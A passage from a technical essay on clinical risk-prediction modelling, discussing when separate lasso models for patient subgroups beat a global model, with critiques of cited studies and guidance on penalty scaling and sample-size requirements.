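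Suppose a blood-pressure prescription in the past year raises the risk score by 0.5 for women with no recorded hypertension, because it is the first sign of a problem. Among women with known hypertension, it lowers the score by 0.5, because those who take their tablets have the disease under control. If half the women with a prescription belong to each group, the average effect is zero and the global model drops the prescription code, even though it changes the score of every woman who has it.

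Effects can cancel even when the groups differ in size, as when an effect of −0.9 in a tenth of the patients cancels an effect of 0.1 in the rest. More data don't prevent this. The threshold $c$ falls as $n$ grows, so a diluted effect eventually exceeds it, but an average effect of exactly zero never does. Craig and colleagues give two groups with opposite coefficients as an example where the pooled lasso fails to find the true predictors.

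Exact cancellation must be rare, but partial cancellation only requires an effect to change direction somewhere. To cure this or dilution, a model has to allow more than one coefficient per code. Separate subgroup models do, and so does a single model with interaction terms. Let $h$ be 1 for patients with the history in question and 0 for the others. If the analyst adds the product $h x_j$ as an extra feature with coefficient $\gamma_j$, the code's total contribution becomes

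$$(\beta_j + \gamma_j h)\,x_j$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the coefficient for patients without the history, and $\gamma_j$ is the difference that the history makes. The model still uses all the patients to estimate what they have in common, so the threshold for a shared effect stays near $c$. The threshold for an effect that exists only in patients with the history is about $c/\sqrt{q}$, as in a separate model, if the analyst standardises the product. An unscaled product has a variance of only $q$, which raises the threshold back to $c/q$. Doubling the number of features raises $c$ by only about 5% when $p$ is 1,000.

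*Sparse estimation for case-control studies with multiple subtypes of cases* (2019) describes a similar compromise, in which each group's coefficient is a common value plus a deviation, with a penalty on both. If the penalty on the deviations is heavy enough, the result is the pooled model, which leaves out what is specific to each group and generally gives biased estimates of each group's coefficients.

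### Absorption

Obesity makes diabetes more likely, and both raise the risk of complications in pregnancy. Suppose that obese women are 30 percentage points more likely to have had diabetes, that past diabetes adds 20 points to the risk of a complication, and that obesity adds another 3 points by other routes. The total effect of obesity is then 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 points. A model that includes the diabetes codes gives obesity only the 3 points, because the diabetes coefficient accounts for the other 6. The sparsity penalty may then remove obesity from the model.

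Epidemiologists call this overadjustment, and splitting the patients into subgroups doesn't avoid it. In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) count stratification and restriction as forms of adjustment, along with adding a variable to a regression. Among women who never had diabetes, obesity still adds only 3 points. To get the 9 points, the analyst has to fit one model to all the women and leave out the diabetes codes.

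Overadjustment can also raise a risk factor's rank. Smit and colleagues simulated the effect of education on breast cancer, with smoking as an intermediate step. In their simulation, more education lowered the risk by reducing smoking but raised it by other routes. The total effect was 2 percentage points, but adjusting for smoking removed the protective part and increased the estimate to 13 percentage points.

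For a nurse assessing a woman who has never had diabetes, the 3 points are more useful, since the harm that obesity does through past diabetes hasn't happened to her. The 9 points matter more to someone planning a prevention programme. A single list can't serve both purposes, because every coefficient in it depends on the other variables in the model. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* discusses what epidemiologists call the "Table 2 fallacy", the habit of reading such a list as a set of comparable effects. The habit is common. Smit and colleagues cite a review of studies with several risk factors, which found that about seven in ten studies adjusted every factor for all the others.

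Splitting patients by history can introduce a new distortion. Suppose an inherited tendency that isn't in the claims data can cause diabetes, as obesity can, and separately raises the risk of complications. Among women with diabetes, those who aren't obese are then more likely to have the inherited tendency, because something other than obesity must have caused their diabetes. Obesity will look less harmful in that subgroup than it is, and could look protective. A doctor who saw obesity shown as protective would be right to be suspicious, but an analyst could easily mistake it for a real finding about women with diabetes.

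In logistic regression, adjusting for a variable can change another variable's odds ratio for purely mathematical reasons, even when the added variable is not an intermediate step, a common cause or a common effect. So a coefficient that differs between the global and subgroup models is weak evidence that the effect itself differs.

### The list to beat

A global model's explanation for one patient can list each predictor's contribution to that patient's score, and a 0/1 code the patient doesn't have contributes nothing. The case for subgroup models usually starts instead from the model's full predictor list, which includes all the old diabetes codes. Suppose the invented model, with six diabetes codes at 1.5 and raised glucose at 0.9, also has polycystic ovary syndrome at 0.4. For a woman with raised glucose and polycystic ovary syndrome but no diabetes, the list of contributions contains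 only those two, at 0.9 and 0.4, so removing the diabetes codes doesn't require a second model.

The nurses' mock-up worked in much the same way, because it coloured codes in the woman's own record. If she had no diabetes codes, no model could have shown the nurse one. The GROUP-Lasso models could only have changed which of her codes were coloured, and how strongly. That could be useful, but it is a much smaller change than Mozannar and colleagues describe when they contrast a list of old diabetes and hypertension codes with a list of new risk factors.

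Women who have the history still get crowded lists this way, because their old codes contribute a lot. Merging those codes into one line or hiding them fixes this. A fair baseline is therefore the global model's contributions for the codes the patient has, with the known history on one line or left out. Subgroup models have to improve on this baseline by correcting coefficients that dilution or cancellation made wrong. A different list isn't enough to show improvement, because small subgroups produce many differences by chance.

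### Acute kidney injury in hospital patients

*Development and Validation of a Personalized Model With Transfer Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines how often coefficients differ substantially between groups of patients in models of acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function. The study used logistic regressions to predict the injury one day ahead from 1,892 variables in patients' records. The data covered 76,957 hospital stays at the University of Kansas Health System, 7,259 of which (9.4%) involved the injury.

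Besides a global model and separate subgroup models, they built a personalised model for each patient by starting from the global coefficients and continuing training on the 10% of the training data most similar to that patient. This differs from fitting a lasso to each subgroup, but it also lets coefficients vary between patients.

Researchers took the 20 most important predictors in the global model and measured how much each added to the AUROC, first among all patients and then in each of 20 subgroups, which were the admission diagnoses with the highest rates of kidney injury. In 240 of the 400 combinations of predictor and subgroup, the predictor added less than it did among all patients. Across all 400, the contribution fell by an average of 47%. With only these 20 predictors, the global model had an AUROC of 0.61 across the subgroups, and the personalised models had 0.65.

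The 47% probably overstates how much the effects differ. It is an average of ratios, so a predictor that added very little to begin with can produce a huge percentage change. A predictor can also lose strength in a subgroup just because the patients there are more alike. If it mainly separated surgical from medical patients, for example, it would be no use among surgical patients, even with the same coefficient everywhere. Liu and colleagues found that several of the predictors with large changes had similar distributions in the subgroups and the whole population, but that doesn't rule out greater similarity among patients as the cause for the other predictors. The rise from 0.61 to 0.65 is better evidence, because it comes from reweighting the same 20 predictors.

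The global model had an AUROC of 0.75 in these subgroups with all its variables, but only 0.61 with its top 20. The top 20 therefore provided less than half of the model's advantage over guessing, and a nurse who saw only that short list would miss most of what the model used to rank these patients.

Some coefficients varied widely between diagnosis groups. The coefficient for blood calcium was 0.51 among heart surgery patients, about 7.6 times its mean across 63 diagnosis groups, which is consistent with a strongly diluted effect. The effects of age may partly cancel out across groups. Over-65s had a higher rate of kidney injury than the cohort as a whole (10.6% against 9.4%), but among patients admitted with septicaemia and similar infections, the rate was 13.4% in over-65s and 16.6% in under-45s. This reversal could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07).

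Despite such varied effects, separate subgroup models did no better than the global model across the 20 high-risk subgroups. Both had an AUROC of 0.75. Having less data apparently hurt the subgroup models about as much as having their own coefficients helped. Starting them from the global coefficients raised their AUROC to 0.78, and the personalised models reached 0.79.

The average hides large differences. Liu and colleagues also tested 20 subgroups that earlier studies had examined, four of which appear below.

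| Patients | Hospital stays | With kidney injury | AUROC, global | AUROC, subgroup | AUROC, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | 1,803 | 466 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Sepsis | 2,306 | 349 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Over 65 | 16,609 | 1,759 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Knee replacement | 1,398 | 57 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Heart surgery patients resemble one another and differ from other patients, so a separate model for them was a large improvement. Patients with severe infections are a much more mixed group, and their separate model was worse than the global one. The knee replacement model had only 57 training cases, and its predictions were close to guessing. Lack of cases is a less convincing explanation for the result in the over-65s, who had 1,759. Splitting by age probably doesn't separate patients whose risk factors work differently.

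## Choosing the subgroups

In the kidney-injury study, a separate model was a large improvement for heart surgery patients but didn't help the over-65s, so the benefit depends heavily on how the analyst chooses the subgroups. Patients in a good subgroup have similar coefficients, and enough of them have the outcome to estimate those coefficients. It must also be clear from the record, on the day of the prediction, which subgroup a patient belongs to.

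### Writing the definition by hand

Most analysts start with a short definition that a clinician could write by hand, such as "any diabetes code before today". The pregnancy system defines its four history subsets this way. A hand-written definition uses no outcome data and stays the same when someone refits the model, and a nurse can check it against the record. It also removes the known history from the predictor list.

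A natural clinical category may not separate patients whose risk factors work differently. If so, the subgroups' lists of risk factors will look like noisier copies of the global list, and the subgroup models will rank patients within each subgroup no better than the global model does.

With $k$ yes/no conditions there are $2^k$ possible combinations, or cells. Bhavnani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Framework for Modeling and Interpreting Patient Subgroups Applied to Hospital Readmission* that the 31 diseases in one standard index give 2,147,483,648 combinations. Even with far fewer conditions, some cells will have very few events (patients with the outcome). If a dataset has 1,000 events and each condition is present in one in ten of them, independently of the others, then on average only one event will have any three given conditions together.

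| Conditions | Cells | Average events per cell | Events in the cell with every condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 500 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 250 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 125 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 0.01 |

Real diseases tend to occur together, so the last column is too pessimistic, but the average hides the small cells in real data too. Before fitting anything, an analyst should count the events in every cell and merge or drop the cells that have too few. The next section discusses how many are enough. If most patients in a cell have the outcome, the analyst should instead count the patients without it. In the pregnancy training data, for example, only about ten of the 89 women with both histories had no complication.

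One compromise is to name the candidate conditions by hand and use the data to choose among their combinations. Pölsterl, Singh and colleagues (2015) did this in *Stratification of coronary artery disease patients for revascularization procedure* for patients who received a stent, a mesh tube that holds a narrowed heart artery open. They allowed splits by age (above 60 or not), sex and diabetes. A subgroup can take either value of each condition or ignore it, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 candidate subgroups. The researchers combined these into 47 trees, each dividing the patients differently, and kept the tree that predicted best on the training data.

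The researchers excluded any subgroup with fewer than 100 cases or fewer than 10 events. These minimums are low, but they still had an effect. Only about 620 of the 1,820 procedures with follow-up used drug-coated stents, so the eight subgroups of the full three-way split could not all have reached 100 cases.

For death, heart attack or thrombosis within a year, the median AUROC rose from 0.76 with a global model to 0.85 with the subgroup models. The gain was smaller for the same events within three years (0.71 to 0.75) and for re-narrowing of the artery (0.57 to 0.61). Some of the improvement may come from the choice of measurements rather than from different coefficients, because the hospital had not recorded every measurement for every patient and each subgroup model could use whichever set suited its own patients. Pölsterl and colleagues used a ridge penalty, so their models don't produce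 short lists of predictors.

### Dates, gaps and changes of subgroup

A subgroup definition such as "history of diabetes" needs a date. The pregnancy data contain ten prediction dates for each woman, and a diabetes code might first appear between the fourth and the fifth. If the analyst assigns subgroups from the complete record, that woman's first four rows go into the diabetes subgroup because of a code that nobody had entered yet. If the code is for gestational diabetes in the current pregnancy, the mistake is worse because the outcome becomes part of the subgroup definition. An affected subgroup typically has a very high event rate in the training data and a much lower one after the system goes live. The safe rule is to use only what was on record before each prediction date. Mozannar and colleagues don't say whether they updated a woman's subgroup from one date to the next.

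An empty record doesn't establish that a patient has no history of a condition. A woman who joined the insurer last month has no diabetes codes, whether or not she has diabetes. Suppose 5% of women have diabetes and a third of them have no code for it. Then about 1.7% of the "no history" subgroup has diabetes, and anything that indicates diabetes, such as a prescription for glucose test strips, will be a strong predictor there. Diabetes supplies near the top of the subgroup's list of predictors are a good sign that it includes women with uncoded diabetes. One remedy is to count an empty record as "no history" only after a minimum period of insurance cover, perhaps a year, and to put women with empty records and shorter cover in a third category, "unknown". If that category is too small for its own model, the global model can explain their predictions.

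Patients also change subgroup. When a new hypertension code moves a woman to another subgroup, her risk may hardly change, since it comes from the global model, but her list of reasons changes completely. A nurse who spoke to her last week will wonder why. The team should decide in advance when a switch takes effect, and the screen should show the code that caused it. The training data must follow the same rule, with each row assigned to the subgroup the woman belonged to on that row's date. Even if her rows fall in different subgroups, they must all be in either the training set or the test set.

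### Learning rules from the outcome

An analyst who doubts the clinical categories can have an algorithm search for better ones. Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups*, tried this on 12,172 intensive care admissions at Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands. All the patients had left intensive care for an ordinary ward, and about 7% returned to intensive or medium care within seven days. Each patient had 550 features, most of which summarised a vital sign, lab test or drug over the first day, the last day or the whole stay, for example by its average, maximum or number of measurements.

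The algorithm looks for short rules that pick out patients with an unusual readmission rate. A narrow rule can isolate a very distinctive group, but the group must be large enough to estimate its rate reliably, so the search balances distinctiveness against size. A reader can understand each rule by itself. Many older methods rank their rules and apply the second only to patients who don't meet the first, so a reader has to keep all the earlier rules in mind. If a patient meets two of the algorithm's rules, the predicted risk is the readmission rate among everyone who meets either of them.

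The search produced five rules. Yang and colleagues then fitted a separate logistic regression with a lasso penalty to the patients covered by each rule. The number of events in the table below is the number of patients multiplied by the readmission rate.

| Rule | Patients | Readmitted | Events | Nonzero coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. High urea, fast breathing on the last day | 494 | 22.3% | 110 | 30 |
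| 2. Slow blood clotting, high urea | 548 | 19.9% | 109 | 22 |
| 3. High white cell count on the last day | 464 | 16.2% | 75 | 2 |
| 4. Potassium measured six or more times on the first day, no heart or chest surgery | 1,979 | 13.1% | 259 | 56 |
| 5. Heart or chest surgery, platelets measured at least twice on the first day, last urea below 9.2 | 3,922 | 1.9% | 75 | 14 |
| None of these | 3,220 | 5.9% | 190 | – |

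The length of each rule's feature list roughly follows its number of events. Rule 4 has the most events and the longest list, rules 1 and 2 come next on both counts, and rules 3 and 5 come last. The number of patients is a much worse predictor of length, since rule 5 covers twice as many patients as rule 4 but has a quarter as many coefficients. Events don't fully explain the lengths either. Rules 3 and 5 have the same number of events, but rule 3's list has 2 features and rule 5's has 14.

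A risk factor may be missing from a subgroup's list only for lack of data. Yang and colleagues conclude that features related to infection strongly influence readmission under rules 2 and 4 but seem irrelevant under the others. However, rule 4 has more than twice as many events as any other rule, so its model is the most likely to detect a moderate effect. The model for rule 3 kept only two features, so nearly everything looks irrelevant in it. Its patients also all have a high white cell count, so one of the main signs of infection varies less among them. The charts behind the conclusion show only the ten largest coefficients, so an infection feature could be among the 30 in the model for rule 1 without appearing in its chart.

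The rules also overlap. The group sizes add up to 10,627, but the training data included only 9,737 patients, so up to 890 patients met more than one rule, or as many as one in seven of those who met any. Pooling the groups gives such a patient a single predicted risk but still leaves two lists of reasons, and a hospital would have to decide which one to show.

A deeper problem is that the search finds groups that differ in risk, but separate models are useful when coefficients differ. If one group has three times the readmission rate of another but every coefficient is the same, splitting them only wastes data. Two groups can also have the same readmission rate and opposite coefficients, and the search can miss that difference. Trees with a linear model in each leaf come closer to what is needed. *Efficient Subgroup Analysis via Optimal Trees with Global Parameter Fusion* (2026) fits a regression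 in each leaf and determines, variable by variable, whether two leaves should share a coefficient.

Rules 4 and 5 also have a practical weakness because they depend on how often staff ordered a test. If the hospital changed its routine for measuring potassium, patients would move between subgroups without becoming more or less ill. Changes in subgroup sizes over time after launch are a warning sign of this problem.

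As a predictor, the set of five rules had an AUROC of 0.705 on the test patients, compared with 0.686 for an ordinary decision tree with 27 rules and 0.752 for XGBoost. The comparison doesn't include the five lasso models or a global lasso, so it can't show whether the separate models fit these patients better than a single model would.

### A tree restricted to known risk factors

Learned subgroups are easier to explain if the algorithm may split patients only on factors that doctors already recognise. *Interpretable subgroup learning-based modeling framework* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with a method called iSLIM. The study used the records of 11,559 patients with type 2 diabetes at the University of Kansas Medical Center, 45% of whom had diabetic kidney disease. iSLIM built a tree that could split patients only on seven established risk factors, including age,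 sex, obesity and hypertension. At each step it made the split that most improved sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags.

The final tree used only age, obesity and sex. Its five subgroups were obese patients under 65, other women under 65, other men under 65, older women and older men. The researchers required at least 650 patients in each subgroup. The subgroup with the fewest events had 754, about ten times the smallest number in Leiden. The researchers then built a model for each subgroup with LightGBM, a program much like XGBoost. They started each model from the global one to limit the harm from having less data.

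Average sensitivity was 0.807, which is 0.110 higher than the global model's. Precision, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, fell from 0.735 to 0.666. The paper doesn't give the specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the model doesn't flag, but we can estimate it from the other figures. If the averages applied to all patients together, 1,000 patients would divide up as follows.

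| Per 1,000 patients | Global model | Subgroup models |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased and flagged | 312 | 361 |
| Diseased and missed | 135 | 86 |
| Healthy kidneys but flagged | 112 | 181 |
| Healthy kidneys, not flagged | 441 | 372 |

Specificity fell from about 0.80 with the global model to 0.67 with the subgroup models, which found 49 more patients with the disease and raised 69 more false alarms. Lowering the global model's cut-off would also find more cases and raise more false alarms. Liu and colleagues set each model's cut-off to maximise sensitivity plus specificity, and the two approaches have nearly equal totals (1.49 for the global model and 1.48 for the subgroup models). Their argument that missing a case of kidney disease is worse than a false alarm is a good reason to lower the cut-off, but not to split the patients.

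The average AUROC also fell, from 0.814 to 0.795, although this comparison may be unfair to the subgroup models. Ranking a typical 75-year-old above a typical 40-year-old raises a global model's AUROC across all patients, but a model for a single age group never compares such patients. *Categorical Co-Frequency Analysis* (2019), a study of hospital readmissions, makes a fairer comparison by scoring the baseline model within the same subgroups as the separate regressions and then comparing the weighted averages.

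Splitting patients on a continuous measurement, unlike splitting on a yes/no history, may leave it as a predictor within the subgroups. In the iSLIM study, age was the top feature in all three younger subgroups, even though the tree had already split on age. A cut at 65 still groups everyone from 18 to 65 together, so the model can use the wide variation in age that remains. In both older subgroups, the top feature was an alert in the hospital's software about a basic inpatient care plan, from which a doctor would learn very little about a patient's kidneys.

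The top-20 lists of the five subgroups contained 58 different features. The number could have ranged from 20, if the lists were identical, to 100, if they had no features in common. Some of this variety may reflect real differences between the subgroups, but lists that change easily from sample to sample would also produce it.

### Clustering patients by similarity

Clustering groups patients with similar records, normally without using the outcome. It can therefore include patients whose outcome isn't known yet, and the same clusters can serve several prediction tasks. But the analyst has to choose a measure of similarity and often the number of clusters. Yang and colleagues point out that two patients can also end up in different clusters because of features unrelated to the risk being predicted.

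*Towards Personalised Patient Risk Prediction Using Temporal Hospital Data Trajectories* (2024) groups intensive-care patients into six clusters by how their measurements changed over time and fits a mortality model in each. Five of the six models had a better F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, than a model for all the patients. F1 tends to be higher where the outcome is more common, so the model for a cluster with many deaths can score well without ranking patients by risk any better. Age was the most important feature in most of the cluster models. According to the paper, someone would have to work out what kind of patient each cluster contains before a hospital could use the clusters.

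New patients must also be assigned to a cluster, which may require another model. The review *Clustering-Based Outcome Models for Clinical Studies* (2026) describes a study of pain in diabetic nerve disease that combined two classification methods to assign each new patient to a cluster, then made the prediction with that cluster's penalised regression. It would be hard to explain to a nurse why a patient was assigned to a particular cluster.

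Clusters can be stable and make clinical sense without improving predictions. Bhavnani and colleagues grouped Medicare patients readmitted to hospital by their shared diseases. They included only diseases linked to readmission, so they did use the outcome to some extent. For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, they found four subgroups. The diseases clustered in nearly the same way in both halves of the data, with an agreement score of 0.92 out of 1, and a lung specialist found the subgroups clinically meaningful. Yet adding subgroup membership to a model of readmission raised its AUROC only from 0.624 to 0.625. The improvement was no larger for heart failure or for hip and knee replacement.

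This is a weak test of separate models, though. The diseases that determined a patient's subgroup were already in the model, so adding subgroup membership gave it almost no new information. As a single extra variable, membership could raise or lower the predicted risk for a whole subgroup, but it couldn't change any disease's coefficient within that subgroup. The result does show that neither a reproducible cluster nor a specialist's approval proves that a subgroup needs its own model.

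### Looking for patients the global model gets wrong

Another approach is to fit the global model first and then search for patients it fits poorly. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) grows a tree that splits patients by how well an existing model predicts their outcomes. The basic algorithm needs a score for each patient, such as the squared error. AUROC can only be computed for a group, so the paper adds a second algorithm for such measures. However, large errors don't always mean the coefficients are wrong, because some patients' outcomes are harder to predict.

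*Contrasting Global and Patient‐Specific Regression Models via a Neural Network Representation* (Behrens, Stolz and colleagues, 2026) compares the coefficients themselves. The data covered 217 patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and included 76 lung and body measurements and a questionnaire score for how badly the disease affected each patient's life. The researchers trained on 173 patients and tested on the other 44.

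With 76 measurements and so few patients, hardly anyone has close neighbours. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to compress the measurements into four numbers. The network could approximately reconstruct the original measurements from these numbers, which also helped to predict the score. The researchers then fitted one global regression on the four numbers, and a local regression for each patient that gave more weight to similar patients. They flagged a patient if a local coefficient fell outside the 95% confidence interval of the global one. Flagged patients who deviated on the same coefficient in the same direction formed a subgroup.

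This produced subgroups of 30 and 20 patients. The 30 differed from other patients in how their score depended on a measurement related to lung capacity, and the 20 in how it depended on one related to air trapped in the lungs. The global coefficient for trapped air was small (0.11, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.22), which is consistent with a subgroup effect being diluted across all patients. The main attraction of this approach is that it can find effects hidden by the average. For example, a conventional stepwise search for interactions missed the second subgroup because it considered only measurements associated with the score across all patients.

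The evidence that these subgroups are real is weak. The flagging rule accounts for the uncertainty in the global coefficient but ignores the larger uncertainty in the local one, which is estimated from fewer patients. Suppose a local regression effectively uses a fifth of the data and there are no true differences. The local coefficient then varies around the global one with a standard deviation of about twice the global standard error, so it falls outside the interval about a third of the time. Because similar patients have nearly the same neighbours, these false flags form clusters that look like real subgroups.

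Behrens and colleagues report that local models reduced the typical prediction error from 0.83 to 0.73 in the subgroup of 30 and from 0.99 to 0.83 in the subgroup of 20, compared with reductions of 0.05 or 0.06 for other patients. But these are errors on the training patients, and the researchers had selected the subgroups because their local models differed from the global one, so a larger improvement was almost guaranteed. The subgroups were also fairly stable over 15 runs with different random starting values for the network, so they don't depend much on those values. However, all 15 runs used the same patients.

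Six test patients fell into each subgroup. The unusual relationships remained significant after the researchers added these patients to the original ones. This isn't an independent check, because 30 of the 36 patients in the larger expanded subgroup, and 20 of the 26 in the smaller one, came from the data that had suggested the pattern.

Behrens and colleagues sensibly present the flags as an exploratory tool. If patients with trapped air stand out, a lung specialist can define that subgroup using ordinary lung measurements. The analyst can then count the events in the subgroup and test the definition on patients whose data weren't used to find it.

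## Fitting each subgroup model: sample size and stability

A list of predictors from a lasso fitted to 89 women looks as reliable as one from a lasso fitted to 7,000. The procedure below should produce a list that changes little if the set of patients changes slightly, and it shows which predictors would drop out.

1. Split the patients, not the rows, into training and test sets, and do the same for the folds of any cross-validation. Use the same split as for the global model.
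2. Drop every feature that has the same value for all the training patients in the subgroup, along with codes that only a handful of them have.
3. Merge codes that mean the same thing, and merge columns that are identical within the subgroup.
4. Scale the features, using only the subgroup's training patients to calculate the standard deviations.
5. Tune the penalty strength by cross-validation inside the subgroup, repeating it with several random divisions into folds.
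6. Fit the lasso and convert its coefficients back to the 0/1 scale.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 on at least 100 random samples of the training patients, and record which features each refit keeps.
8. Report each feature with its selection frequency, the share of refits that kept it.

Splitting the data by row does the most damage. If a woman has rows on both sides of the split, a model can use an unusual combination of codes to match her to the outcome in her training rows. Cross-validation then favours a light penalty, and the model selects many codes that are specific to a few individuals.

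Merging codes also matters more in a small subgroup, where unrelated rare codes often belong to the same one or two patients. Their columns are then identical, and no method can determine from the data which code matters. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes*, translated older diagnosis codes into the current system and cut each to its first three characters, which left 1,908 codes. This loses detail but removes many near-duplicates before the lasso selects among them.

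### Penalty settings don't carry over

It is tempting to tune the penalty once, on the global model, and reuse the setting in every subgroup. As scikit-learn's *Scaling the regularization parameter for SVCs* explains, the library multiplies the summed misfit by $C$, so the misfit term grows with the number of patients and the penalty doesn't. Write $\ell_i$ for the misfit of patient $i$. Dividing the whole objective by $Cn$ leaves the solution unchanged and shows how heavy the penalty is per patient:

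$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i + \frac{1}{Cn}\sum_j |\beta_j|$$

With the same $C$ and a tenth of the patients, the penalty per patient is ten times as heavy. A smaller sample does need a heavier penalty because chance associations are larger, but they grow only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. When $n$ falls to a tenth, the noise threshold $c = \sigma\sqrt{2\log p/n}$ rises by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

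Reusing $\lambda$ in the R package glmnet can cause the opposite error. The package averages the misfit over patients, so the penalty per patient stays the same, which is too light for a small subgroup.

| Subgroup one-tenth the size | Penalty per patient, relative to the global model |
|---|---|
| Same $C$ in scikit-learn | 10 |
| What theory asks for | 3.2 |
| Same $\lambda$ in glmnet | 1 |

An analyst who reuses $C$ will therefore get too short a list of risk factors and may conclude that few matter in the subgroup, while reusing $\lambda$ will produce a long list with many spurious factors. In both programs, the correction is to multiply the global setting by 3.2. In a scikit-learn demonstration using a related linear classifier with 300 features, the best setting varied less across sample sizes after rescaling by the square root of the sample size.

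The corrected value is only a sensible starting point for the search. In the pregnancy data, at $C = 0.001$, a code's frequency would have to differ by an impossible 225 percentage points between the two classes for the code to enter the model for women with both histories. The square-root correction lowers this threshold to about 25 points, and keeping the penalty per row constant would lower it to 2.7. But with about ten training women in the smaller class, the frequency of a code that one woman in five has would typically differ by about 13 points between the classes by chance. A threshold of 2.7 points would therefore admit almost any code, and with thousands of codes to try, even a threshold of 25 points would admit some by chance.

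The refits in step 7 have the same problem. Refitting on half the patients with $C$ unchanged doubles the penalty per patient, when multiplying it by 1.4 would be enough, so the refits keep too few features.

### What limits a subgroup model

The amount of information in a yes/no outcome is roughly proportional to $n\varphi(1-\varphi)$, where $n$ is the number of patients and $\varphi$ is the share who have the outcome. For 10,000 patients with 50 events, this is about 50. For 1,000 patients with 500 events, it is 250, five times as much from a tenth of the patients. The analyst should therefore judge sample size by the number of events, or by the number of patients without the outcome if most have it.

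Repeated rows from the same woman add much less information than independent rows would. If every pair of a woman's ten rows has a correlation of 0.8, the ten rows are equivalent to about $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.8) = 1.2$ independent rows. On that assumption, the 890 rows for women with both histories are equivalent to about 109 independent rows.

Rare codes are a separate problem, which plenty of events overall won't fix. Take a subgroup of 1,000 patients with 100 events, and compare two codes that have no effect on the outcome. The usual approximation for the standard error of a code's coefficient, on its own in an unpenalised logistic regression, is

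$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}+\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{d}}$$

where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ count the patients with the code and the outcome, with the code only, with the outcome only and with neither. If 200 patients have the code and 20 of them have the outcome, the standard error is 0.26, and chance could easily produce an odds ratio of 1.7. If ten patients have the code and one of them has the outcome, the standard error is 1.06, and chance could produce an odds ratio of 8. A rare code with a huge coefficient is therefore a common sight near the top of a small subgroup's list, especially if the analyst ranks on the 0/1 scale.

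### How many patients are enough?

For decades the standard advice was to have at least ten events per candidate predictor. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes such rules as oversimplified because they ignore how strong the predictors are and how they are correlated. A group led by the statistician Richard Riley replaced these rules with three conditions: the model shouldn't be badly overfitted, its apparent fit should be close to its real fit, and the data should be sufficient to estimate the average risk precisely.

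The overfitting condition is usually the strictest. It uses the calibration slope, which an analyst gets by regressing the outcomes of new patients on the model's scores. A slope of 1 means the predictions are spread out correctly, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models*, give the formula for the sample size that should produce an average slope of $S$, normally 0.9:

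$$n = \frac{p}{(S-1)\,\log\!\left(1 - R^2/S\right)}$$

Here $p$ is the number of candidate coefficients, including those the final model drops, and $R^2$ is the Cox–Snell $R^2$, which measures how much of the variation in the outcome the model explains.

The required sample size can differ considerably between conditions. With 19 coefficients, an outcome in 18.5% of patients and a generous $R^2$ of 0.356, *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* calculates 378 participants for overfitting, 488 for apparent fit and 232 for average risk. The study needs the largest of these, 488 participants with 91 events.

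*A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population‑based risk* describes a recent pregnancy project that needs at least 12,196 deliveries, with about 927 events, to fit a model with 118 coefficients for an outcome that occurs in 7.6% of deliveries. The pregnancy-care system had 12,243 women in total and more than 100,000 features.

We can rearrange the formula to calculate how many candidate coefficients each of that system's training sets could support. Like the protocol, the table assumes that explained variation is 20% of the maximum possible for each event rate.

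| Training set | Women | Candidate coefficients supported |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7,345 | 120 |
| Neither history | 6,344 | 96 |
| Hypertension | 727 | 12 |
| Diabetes | 185 | 3 |
| Both | 89 | 1 |

The two smallest subgroups are also too small to estimate the average risk to within five percentage points, which is the easiest condition to meet. That would take about 350 women with a history of diabetes and 160 with both histories.

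Even the figure of 96 is optimistic, because weak models need more data. For 12 predictors and a 10% event rate, Pavlou and colleagues list a minimum of 1,390 patients if the AUROC is 0.75 and 4,120 if it is 0.65, or 12 and 34 events per predictor. Removing the strongest predictor by splitting on it tends to leave a weak model. At an AUROC of 0.65, the no-history subgroup could support only about 30 coefficients. (For very strong models the formula errs the other way. Pavlou and colleagues found that it asks for too few patients, and that the number should rise by at least half at an AUROC of 0.85 and double at 0.90.)

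These formulas describe regression without a penalty. A lasso can handle more candidates than they allow if few of the candidates matter, and *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* cautions that the guidelines are not specifically designed for methods that select variables or shrink coefficients. The table therefore isn't a hard limit, but a subgroup with data for three coefficients has too little data to choose among thousands. *Clinical and Laboratory Prediction of Histopathologically Complicated Acute Appendicitis* had 111 events for 50 candidate coefficients, when about 340 were needed according to the formula, and it acknowledges that the lasso doesn't remove the resulting uncertainty.

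For the lasso itself, simulation is a better guide. In *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026) generate thousands of models at a given sample size, using the analyst's planned fitting method, and examine how their performance varies. The analyst can then set a stricter target than good average performance, such as a 90% chance that the calibration slope falls between 0.9 and 1.1. This matters when fitting several models, because if each of four subgroup models independently has an 80% chance of being adequate, the chance that all four are adequate is only 41%.

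### Unreliable penalties in small samples

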